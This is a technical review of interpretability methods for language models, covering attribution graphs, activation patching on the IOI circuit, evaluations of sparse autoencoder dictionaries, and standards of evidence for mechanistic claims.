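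Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream that layer $i$ reads, $\hat m^{(i)}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, and $W_d^{(j \to i)}$ contains the directions that layer $j$'s latents write at layer $i$. The trained dictionaries had up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a replacement model. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, the researchers used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Errors in one layer also affect the next, so they can accumulate.

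To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that the local version differs mainly in adding the reconstruction errors back in, so every MLP output has its original value. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the local model's output is identical to the original's, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

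With these quantities fixed, latents affect one another linearly. If latent $s$ has strength $f_s$ and connects to latent $t$ with weight $w_{st}$, the edge from $s$ to $t$ in the attribution graph is $f_s w_{st}$. The edges into $t$ add up to its value before the JumpReLU. The graph also includes the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. An algorithm then removes the parts that have little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

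One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents that promote the word's first letter, and these lead to latents that promote "DAG". To make the graph readable, the researchers group similar latents by hand, such as three for "Digital" that differ only in the spelling and context they respond to. Feature splitting often makes this grouping necessary. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", and the researchers found no latent that was active on all of them.

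The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by intervening on the original model. For "36 + 59", they set the latents for a final digit of 6 to the negative of their normal strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, and the latents for the sum's approximate size hardly changed. This supports the claim that the model calculates the last digit and the approximate size separately. The final 8 is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, but negating the latents for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The interventions therefore did not establish a simple rule for what happens when one of the two calculations is disrupted.

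They also compared the graphs with the results of many interventions. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement became much worse over more layers. The case studies are a lenient test because the researchers usually altered whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

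In their companion study, Lindsey and colleagues estimated, by their own judgement, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures something different from the 50% match in next tokens. A replacement model could match the original model's next token without producing a readable graph, and a graph could reveal one important step while leaving much of the computation unexplained.

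The comparison with ordinary transcoders gives David's conclusion some support. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with transcoders trained for each layer. The rest came from reconstruction errors. Cross-layer graphs also have shorter paths, averaging 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 in another example. But they say that separate transcoders, or even neurons, can also produce useful graphs, and the Dallas example supports this.

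Shorter paths can also hide real steps. In the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version replaced these repeated latents with only first-layer latents for Copenhagen. If the model does use the longer process, the shorter graph misrepresents it. The sparsity penalty could favor the shorter path, because one latent that writes to many layers may incur a smaller penalty than a chain of latents that each write to one.

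Some graphs are uninformative because the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations poorly on that prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so they could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when the model gave its answer because a latent was switched off. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, so even this method sometimes depends on someone choosing the right contrast.

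According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and circuits, researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend attribution graphs.

### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Holding the attention weights fixed makes the graph linear, but it also leaves out why a head attends where it does. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph contains a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The graph omits the important step, in which an induction head finds "Sally" because it came after the previous "Aunt". Earlier methods could reveal this step. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, which fixed attention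 weights would hide.

A graph can leave out much of how the model reaches an answer. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter "B" beside the option 1945, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three latents that were active on correct options and confirmed their importance with interventions, but could only guess how these latents direct attention to the right letter.

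Most of their interventions also held the attention weights fixed, so they could not reveal such omissions. Letting the model recompute its attention after an edit tests the latent's whole effect. If the results are very different from those with fixed attention, attention probably plays an important part.

Latents can also help to explain the attention weights themselves. Before the softmax, the score for attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is the match between a query and a key. Each is a linear function of the residual stream, leaving normalisation aside. If the stream is approximately a sum of latents at both positions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

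$$r_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, r_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b.$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of latent $a$ at position $i$, and the formula omits biases and reconstruction errors. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one important pair might be a latent for "the current word is Aunt" at the last position and a latent for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach but warned about the number of pairs. If 100 latents are active at each position, every head has 10,000 latent pairs for each pair of positions. Several heads may also contribute to the same effect, so examining one head at a time can be misleading. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used such pairs to extend attribution graphs with explanations of attention, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

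A high score for one position does not fully explain the attention it receives, because the softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. If a pair of latents adds 2 to every score in the softmax, including the current word's own, the attention weights do not change. The researcher therefore has to find the pairs that raise the score of "Sally" more than the scores of the other words.

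## Whether learned features recover circuits found by hand

The IOI circuit offers a check on learned dictionaries, because patching has already identified many of the heads that matter for the task and some of the information they pass on. A dictionary that describes the same computation should agree with this account or help to correct it. But it can agree in four different ways:

| Kind of agreement | What it would mean on the IOI task |
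|---|---|
| Same locations | The latents that matter belong to the heads and token positions that patching identified |
| Same variables | Some latents track the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order of the names |
| Same connections | Position latents in the induction heads drive position latents in the S-inhibition heads, which redirect the name movers' attention |
| Same power over the output | Changing a few latents alters the answer as much as patching in activations from a sentence with another name |

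Whether a dictionary has a latent matching a feature found by hand is a separate question from whether its latents affect the model's output. A dictionary might have no latent for "Mary" but several that each respond to a different small set of names, and swapping those could still change the answer. A latent could also be active exactly when "Mary" is the indirect object and have no effect on what the model writes.

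### A dictionary built from labels

A learned dictionary's score is hard to judge without knowing how well any dictionary could do. For the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues therefore built a supervised dictionary, which uses labels instead of training to find its directions. They described each prompt $p$ by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the subject's name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). If $a(p)$ is an activation, such as one head's output, the direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is

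$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)].$$

This is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the indirect object, minus the average on all prompts. The other two attributes vary independently of the indirect object, so their effects cancel out in the subtraction. With directions for all three attributes, the reconstruction is

$$\hat a(p) = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}(p)}.$$

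Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) on all prompts, (3, 1) on prompts with Mary and (2, 3) on prompts with Anna. Subtracting the overall average gives a direction of (1, 0) for Mary and (0, 2) for Anna. To turn Mary into Anna in the activation (3.2, 0.9), a researcher subtracts the Mary direction and adds the Anna direction, which gives (2.2, 2.9). This preserves whatever else the activation contained, since the new activation differs from the Anna average by (0.2, −0.1), just as the original differed from the Mary average.

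The formula resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction but is more restrictive, because exactly three directions are active on every prompt, each always at the same strength. Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to calculate the directions for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

Labelling prompts by their first, second and third names, instead of the original three attributes, produced reconstructions that did not approximate the model's behaviour well. Giving each name one direction for coming first and another for coming second produced almost the same reconstructions as the original attributes. The supervised dictionary can therefore fail, so its success with the original attributes is informative.

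### Rebuilding the computation

Makelov and colleagues compared the supervised dictionary with sparse autoencoders they had trained on either IOI prompts or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They intervened on whole groups of heads, such as all the S-inhibition heads, because changing a single head often has little effect.

Their sufficiency test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and divides the resulting logit difference by the normal one. Their necessity test does the reverse, removing the reconstruction and keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error:

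$$a(p) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + \big(a(p) - \hat a(p)\big).$$

If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, this should do as much damage as mean ablation. The score is

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{error}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{normal}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}|}.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 3.3 normally and 0.3 after mean ablation. If it falls to 0.6 when only the error remains, the score is 0.9. If it falls only to 2.7, the score is 0.2, because the error still carries most of the relevant information.

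The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, as did plain autoencoders (with a ReLU and an L1 penalty) trained on IOI prompts. The ones trained on web text did not. Makelov and colleagues suggest that IOI prompts are a much better fit for the task, but the web-text dictionaries were also weak in other ways. Between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead. Most of these dictionaries recovered between 40% and 90% of the model's loss on web text, compared with mean ablation, so some were poor even on the kind of text they were trained on. The experiment shows that these dictionaries were inadequate, but it doesn't show how better ones would do.

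The success of the other dictionaries is also limited evidence for feature discovery. A researcher who trains an autoencoder on IOI prompts, at heads that patching has already identified, has chosen both the behaviour and where to look, leaving only the directions to discover.

### Exchanging one latent for another

The next test measures how well edits made with a dictionary control the model's output. With the supervised dictionary, changing the indirect object from Mary to Anna means adding $u_{\text{IO}=\text{Anna}} - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}$ to the activation. Makelov and colleagues compared this edit with patching in the activation from a prompt about Anna. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicts the same next token after either intervention.

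Learned latents have no labels, so it isn't obvious which ones to exchange. The researchers used a greedy search to choose which latents to remove from the original activation and which to add from the other prompt, to bring the result as close as possible to the other prompt's activation. In the main comparison, they changed at most two latents, the same number of directions as in a supervised edit.

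A dictionary could pass this test without separating the attributes at all. With one latent for each combination of two names and an order, about 100,000 in total, exchanging a single latent would replace everything at once. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of latent $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{f_i d_i \cdot (\hat a - b_d)}{\|\hat a - b_d\|^2},$$

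and the weights of all active latents add up to 1. If two latents contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), their weights are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The latent for a whole combination would have a weight of 1.

| Dictionary | Training data | Editing, compared with the supervised dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, three active latents | IOI prompts | Competitive, and the best of the learned dictionaries overall |
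| Gated | IOI prompts | Competitive |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | IOI prompts | Markedly worse |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, directions frozen at random values | IOI prompts | Worse than with trained directions |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Web text | Poor, sometimes even after changing 32 latents |

The frozen dictionary is an important control because, in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random dictionaries came close to trained ones on several scores. In this test, the trained directions made a clear difference, so the test measures something that the autoencoder learned.

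However, the best result relies on the earlier circuit analysis. Makelov and colleagues allowed the TopK autoencoder three active latents to match the three attributes from that analysis. A researcher without the circuit would not have known to choose this number. The team also tested the gated and TopK designs on IOI only after training them on IOI prompts, so the comparison does not show whether a better design would have fixed the dictionaries trained on web text.

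On another task, the researchers did try a TopK dictionary learned from general training data. They used a four-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories. In each prompt, a child loves an animal and a sport, and the last words are "really loved both". When the researchers used supervised directions to change the animal, the new animal had the highest logit of the six animals in 73% of cases, close to the 77.1% they got by patching. Exchanging up to eight of the TopK dictionary's latents did not achieve the full effect.

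In a second extra task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. With plain autoencoders trained on such sentences, exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as patching in 90% of cases, compared with 38% without any edit. The dictionaries trained on the task's own prompts again did better than those trained on general text, although the two extra tasks also differ in the model and autoencoder design.

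### Recognisable variables, missing variables

To find out whether the latents represent the attributes individually, Makelov and colleagues compared each latent's activity with a list of possible descriptions. The list included "the indirect object is Mary", "the subject comes first", "the subject has a male name", and groups of up to ten names. They gave each latent the description with the highest $F_1$ score. A score of 0.8 means that precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

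Many latents scored above 0.8, and their descriptions matched the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads. Duplicate token heads had latents for the repeated name, induction heads had latents for the order of the names, and the name movers' outputs had latents for the indirect object. This was also true of the dictionaries trained on web text, so they contained many of the right variables even though they could not rebuild the computation or change the answer reliably.

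The latents also suggested some details that the original account lacked. The duplicate token heads in the first layer have latents almost only for names, but head 3.0 also has position latents. The name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside, also contain position information, which the queries may match against. Makelov and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory, and a search through a list of human descriptions cannot reveal a variable missing from the list.

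The learned dictionaries mostly missed a variable that matters in the queries of name mover 10.0. These queries contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and removing either changes $\Delta$ by about 0.5. Across a wide range of dictionary widths and penalties, the autoencoders found latents for up to 85% of the indirect objects but for no more than 22 of the 216 subjects. The likely cause is that the indirect objects' directions are slightly longer and so contribute more to the reconstruction error. The more of these directions the researchers subtracted from the activations before training, the more subject latents appeared. In an artificial example with random directions, a similar difference in length had the same effect.

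The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme. Training on different data or from a different random seed produced similar splits, so overfitting does not fully explain them. Makelov and colleagues also constructed a simple case with two clusters of points, in which a dictionary of 1,000 partly random latents has a lower training loss than an ideal dictionary with one latent per cluster. Splitting a simple variable can therefore reduce the training loss.

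Connections are harder to test, and the evidence on them comes only from the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues split the name movers' attention scores into products between pairs of attribute directions and found that most products were close to zero. The largest were mostly the ones the IOI circuit predicts, which pair the subject's name in the query with the subject's name in the key, and the position in the query with the position in the key.

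Head 10.0 was an exception. The indirect object's name in its query lowers attention to that name, so the head relies on position alone to choose between the two names. The name in the query comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which copied it one layer earlier. The simple picture of separate heads copying "Mary" leaves out this connection between name movers.

### What the position signal encodes

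Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used learned latents to determine how the model represents the subject's position, a question that patching had left open. Wang and colleagues had shown that the IOI circuit relies on this position more than on the subject's name. Variengien, who worked on the original IOI study, said their best guess was a pointer from the second "John" back to the first, based on the distance between them, but called the evidence for it "quite small".

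The evidence came from the experiment with longer openings, which left this distance unchanged. But a longer opening also leaves "John" on the same side of "and". In the original sentence, the first "John" comes after "and" and is six tokens before the second. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" comes before "and" and is eight tokens before the second. The distance and the side always change together in sentences like these, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

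Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 5 with a sum of latents plus the reconstruction error, and looked for latents at the second "John" that affected the answer. The texts that activated these latents suggested a simpler rule, that the signal depends only on whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that kept the name's position relative to "and" but changed almost everything else. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero, a lenient baseline.

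Kissane and colleagues then tested the opposite case by taking the outputs from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and". This should have made little difference if the signal were a general record of position, but they report that the experiment ruled out that explanation.

The two methods worked well together here. Patching had shown which activation to examine, and the latents suggested what it might represent. Further patching then provided the decisive evidence, using a contrast that nobody had thought to try before. The same study used latents to investigate why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. The latents suggested that some heads match a long preceding sequence and others a short one, and further analysis confirmed this.

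### Circuit heads from ten prompts

Autoencoders can also be used only to locate a circuit. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained one on the attention heads' outputs from ten prompts. Five were ordinary IOI sentences, and in the other five a third name replaced the repeated one. They averaged each head's output over all token positions and recorded which of the autoencoder's 200 latents was most active for that head.

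This gives each head a set $P$ of latents that are ever the most active on ordinary prompts and a set $N$ for the altered ones. The head's score is the share of latents that occur only with the ordinary prompts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|P \setminus N|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

If a head uses latents 4, 9 and 17 on ordinary prompts and 9 and 30 on altered ones, its score is 2/4 = 0.5. A high score suggests that the head does something different when a name is repeated.

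O'Neill and Bui compared the highest-scoring heads with published circuits for three tasks, which were IOI, choosing a later year, and completing a program's documentation. Their method ranked the circuits' heads above other heads more reliably than ACDC and two other automatic methods, with one exception on the documentation task. It also found the negative name movers, which had been hard to detect with other algorithms, and usually took less than 15 seconds.

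For IOI, the circuit that best matched the published one had 40 heads, so at least 14 are not among the original 26. The table shows the logit difference when every head outside the circuit takes its value from a corrupted prompt.

| Heads left intact | Number | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 |
| Published circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| Circuit found with the autoencoder | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads outside that circuit | 40 | −2.23 |

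The larger circuit is closer to the full model, but it is not necessarily the better account. Wang and colleagues measured about 3.1 for their own circuit with a different ablation, so a difference of half a unit may be due more to the ablation method than to which heads are included.

The method's success is weaker evidence about learned features in general than its name suggests. The autoencoder has fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, and learns them from prompts designed to isolate the task. The altered prompts use three names, the same contrast that Wang and colleagues used for their ablations. O'Neill and Bui also chose the number of heads by comparing the result with the published circuit, which would not be possible for a new task, though they found that a similar cut-off worked best for IOI and for choosing a later year. The output is also only a list of heads, so a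 researcher would still have to work out what each one does.

### Board positions and facts about cities

Researchers can check learned features without patching in models trained on lists of chess or Othello moves, because a program can calculate the true state of the board after every move. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used such models to test whether latents correspond to facts such as a knight being on a particular square, or to simple strategic configurations.

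We can know the state of a game board without knowing how a model represents it. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection to several tests that use human concepts. For example, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that a model trained on Othello represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the piece is black or white. A test that looked for a latent for "black piece on this square" would count a correct dictionary as a failure, because the same black piece changes from "mine" to "theirs" with every move.

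He and colleagues (2024) used latents to trace how attention heads contribute to circuits in an Othello model, which goes beyond matching latents to board squares. According to O'Neill and Bui, these results suggest that the latents still tended to be polysemantic.

Facts about cities allow a stricter test of separation. RAVEL, a dataset which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, lists several attributes for each subject, such as a city's country, continent and language. A good intervention changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. That same year, Chaudhary and Geiger applied this test to four public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, searching for latents that changed the model's answer about a city's country but not its continent, and vice versa. The dictionaries struggled to match the activation's own coordinates, and none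 came close to directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS).

DAS has an advantage here because it learns from labelled examples of the attribute being tested. It can also find directions that exaggerate an effect. The comparison with ordinary coordinates is stronger evidence against the dictionary. If a dictionary separates features that are mixed together in the activation, selecting from its latents should work better than selecting from the activation's own coordinates.

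The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) supports the same conclusion. It covers four tasks and five models, including some much larger and newer than GPT-2 small, and tests separately whether a method finds the right components and whether it finds the right variables. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding components. DAS was best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder latents were no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's hidden vectors.

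These results are compatible with the successful edits on the IOI task, where the best dictionaries were trained on the task's own prompts. They make it less likely that the dictionaries trained on web text failed only because of something peculiar to IOI or to one old model.

### Known directions and inactive latents

Researchers can be certain of the true features only if they build them in. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network like the one with the pentagon, but with 32 features and eight dimensions. It represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK dictionaries with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if a latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

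Next, Bal presented each feature by itself and checked whether the matching latent was active. In the better dictionary, which used four latents at a time, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matching latents never became active. In a worse dictionary, which used 13 at a time, 18 features counted as recovered, but three of the matching latents never became active. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so these latents had no effect when their supposed feature was present, even though their directions matched almost perfectly.

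The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for the worse dictionary, "up to 77%", from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched latents were inactive. But those 22 include matches below the threshold of 0.90, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above it. The figures of two in 22 and three in 18 come from a later, more carefully controlled run. The worse dictionary also recovered far more features in that run than in the earlier ones, and the difference was much larger than the variation between random seeds. Neither set of figures is therefore a reliable estimate of how often matched latents are inactive.

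The cause of the five failures is clearer than how often such failures occur. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$. A latent along $d$ is active when the first feature is present. Its direction also matches the second feature perfectly if the sign is ignored, but the latent cannot represent that feature because its activation cannot be negative.

Bal also forced these latents to take negative strengths, which raised the second feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The direction was therefore very effective for producing the feature even though it was useless for detecting it, so using one latent for both monitoring and steering can be risky.

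It is less clear that the dictionary was wrong. A comparison that took sign into account would not have matched these latents to these features. With 128 latents for 22 features, the dictionary may well contain another latent that points the right way. The search would have passed over it because one pointing the opposite way matched slightly better.

Bal ran a similar check for 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small. The concepts' directions aren't known, so he estimated each one as the difference between the average activations on eight sentences about the concept and on eight other sentences. Even at a lower threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active. Seven cases from one layer are too few to estimate a rate.

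### When the two accounts disagree

In all the IOI comparisons, the reference circuit was itself found by patching, with contrasts and attributes that people chose. If a dictionary does not match the circuit, the dictionary may be wrong, the circuit may be wrong or incomplete, or both may describe the same computation in different units.

The IOI results contain an example of each. The dictionary for head 10.0 lacks latents for subjects, but removing the subject's direction changes the model's output, so the dictionary missed information the model uses. For the position signal, the latents led to a more precise description than the original one. The third possibility is the hardest to recognise. Makelov and colleagues found that their autoencoders mostly represented names with latents for small, overlapping groups. One latent covered 23 names, many beginning with "E", and in ordinary web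 text it was active before words beginning with "E". It doesn't correspond to a single name, but a few latents like it could together identify one.

This would count as a failure in a comparison of directions. The editing test is fairer because it allows any latents that produce the right change, but that change is still defined by prompts that differ in one of the three chosen attributes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues later found that the object being given, such as a snack, also influences which name GPT-2 small prefers. A latent for the object would have received no credit in the comparison, although it represents something the model uses. Variengien acknowledged a related limit, that the circuit cannot explain the full distribution of the model's outputs.

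Agreement between the learned features and the hand-found circuit is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the two are not independent. Makelov and colleagues trained their autoencoders at the circuit's heads and described the latents in terms of the circuit's attributes, so their tests could not have revealed an important head that patching had missed. They acknowledge that they impose the attributes, and note that the sufficiency and necessity tests do not depend on those attributes.

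The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Almost all the detailed comparisons with circuits use GPT-2 small, and the synthetic tests use even smaller networks. Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries behind attribution graphs, on GPT-2 small too. It chose that model and the task of naming a later year because researchers already know the circuit well. Reusing a known circuit makes results easier to compare, but it tests new methods mainly on computations simple enough for people to have worked out by hand.

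A disagreement between the two accounts is informative when they predict different results for the same intervention. Changing "and" to "alongside" was such a case because it kept the distance between the two occurrences of "John" the same but removed the word that the latents depend on. The outcome did not depend on whether the dictionary or the circuit was treated as the reference.

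## Choosing a method and judging what it shows

Both methods need access to the model's activations, so neither works on a model available only through a chat window. Which one to start with depends mainly on what the researcher already knows. Activation patching needs a behaviour to study, contrasting prompts and a metric, but no training. Trying every head in GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts takes only 146 short runs. Feature discovery needs no hypothesis, but it does need a dictionary trained on the right model and layer. Public collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope cover a few open models. For other models, researchers have to train their own, and Bricken and colleagues used 10 billion activations for a single layer of a tiny model.

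| Question | Start with | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a known difference between prompts matter? | Activation patching | A behaviour, contrasting prompts, a metric |
| Which components pass this information on? | Path patching | A list of important components |
| Which direction carries a variable I can name? | Averages over labelled prompts, or DAS | Labels, or a causal model of the task |
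| What might this activation contain? | A sparse autoencoder | A dictionary that reconstructs the task's prompts well |
| Which steps led to this one answer? | An attribution graph | Transcoders for every layer |
| How can I detect or promote a known concept? | A probe, a prompt or a difference in means | Labelled texts, or just an instruction |

A researcher with a behaviour in mind can start with patching and then examine latents, as Kissane and colleagues did for the position signal in the IOI circuit. If the researcher has no behaviour in mind, it makes more sense to start with latents and write contrasting prompts for the most promising ones.

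Either approach can fail at the first step. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure a network has. If a search for a latent finds nothing, Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the activations, the dictionary's constraints, its training text or its encoder. They recommend changing the suspected one and keeping the other three the same.

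The purpose also determines how closely the units must match the model's own. Suppose two latents each mix sentiment with topic. A linear classifier can still detect sentiment by weighting the two latents suitably, and a researcher can steer sentiment by changing both together. Editing sentiment without affecting topic is much harder if each latent is treated as a separate concept. Joshi and colleagues propose that classification is the least demanding use, followed by steering and then editing individual facts, but they leave open how well this ranking holds in practice.

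### Five claims and the evidence for them

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three levels of Pearl's causal ladder, from association to intervention to counterfactuals. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change to an activation would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it had answered. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level.

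The third kind of question is easier to answer for a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But the researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed. Removing the name mover heads on an IOI prompt has a small effect if the backup heads can respond and a much larger one if they cannot. Joshi and colleagues treat the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual answer as open.

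Lamsiyah and colleagues use a different scale, which grades the evidence for a claim as weak, moderate or stronger. The table below combines the two approaches and lists the minimum evidence needed for each of five common claims.

| Claim | Least evidence | Controls | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model represents X" | A probe predicts X on new texts | An untrained model, and texts that separate X from properties that usually accompany it | The probe fails on those texts |
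| "This latent means X" | The description predicts the latent's activity on new texts with and without X | Near misses for X, and similar latents | The latent responds to the near misses or misses many cases of X |
| "Changing this alters Y" | An edit changes Y on new prompts | Leaving in the reconstruction error, and random edits of the same size | Random edits change Y just as much |
| "The model normally uses X to do Y" | Swapping in values of X from other ordinary prompts changes Y as predicted | Patching the whole activation, and testing other routes | The effect depends on a route that is normally inactive |
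| "This circuit is how the model does Y" | The circuit matches the model on each kind of prompt, and each claimed connection passes its own test | Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model | Parts outside the circuit change Y, or an incompatible circuit does equally well |

"Represents" is the most ambiguous word in the table. The minimum evidence listed for it shows only that X can be decoded from the activations, but many readers will take the word to mean that the model uses X, which is the fourth claim. Even the evidence for decoding depends on which texts are used. If the honest texts are also the formal ones, a probe or latent for formality will look exactly like one for honesty in that dataset.

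The right near misses for testing a latent depend on its description. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent for a grammatical property should respond to that property whatever the words are, while a latent for one word need not respond once that word is replaced. They also discuss supposed reasoning latents, which researchers can test by rewriting a text without changing its meaning, or by inserting a phrase typical of reasoning into text that contains none. A latent whose activation depends on the phrase is not a latent for reasoning, though it may still be useful for steering.

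For interventions, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend choosing controls that suit the claim instead of running every available one. An edit that also changes unrelated outputs is less specific than hoped, but it still affects Y. An ablation that has no effect does not refute the fourth claim, because another part of the model may have taken over.

An arrow in a circuit diagram can mean that two latents are active together, that their directions match, that a gradient links them, or that an intervention on one changed the other. Only an intervention tests a causal connection, so Lamsiyah and colleagues want researchers to state which kind they mean. Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the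 circuit approximated the model.

Papers often claim more than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence, under human supervision. It rated 53.5% of the claims as open to a stronger reading than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper called a patching result "the circuit". The 53.5% figure is uncertain. It falls to 47.0% without cases that rest only on conventional phrases, and the same model gave 41.9% when it repeated the ratings with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also classify "encodes" inconsistently, as counterfactual in their rating guide but associational in their checklist for researchers. Their study measures how readers could understand the wording of claims, not how many findings are wrong.

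### Why activity does not predict an effect

Researchers often choose latents by how closely their activity follows a behaviour and then try to change the behaviour by editing them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how closely a latent's activity follows a behaviour generally cannot predict how editing the latent will affect that behaviour.

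Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, which are equal on every ordinary prompt, and that the output always has the same value as they do. All four formulas below fit these observations:

| Formula for the output | Output at (4, 4) | Output at (5, 4) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| $2x_2 - x_1$ | 4 | 3 | −1 |

A latent that follows the first coordinate correlates perfectly with the output in every row, but raising that coordinate alone may raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. More prompts of the same kind would not show which, because the two coordinates always change together in them.

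The general proof works the same way. Let $F(x)$ be the output for activation $x$, let $x_1$ now stand for one of the observed activations, and let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. The function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ for every observed activation. But the average effect of an edit whose mean is $u$ changes by $u \cdot \zeta$, which can be any number if $u$ lies even partly outside the observed differences. No score calculated only from activations and outputs can then fix the size or sign of the effect, whether it is a correlation, a difference between averages or a probe's coefficient.

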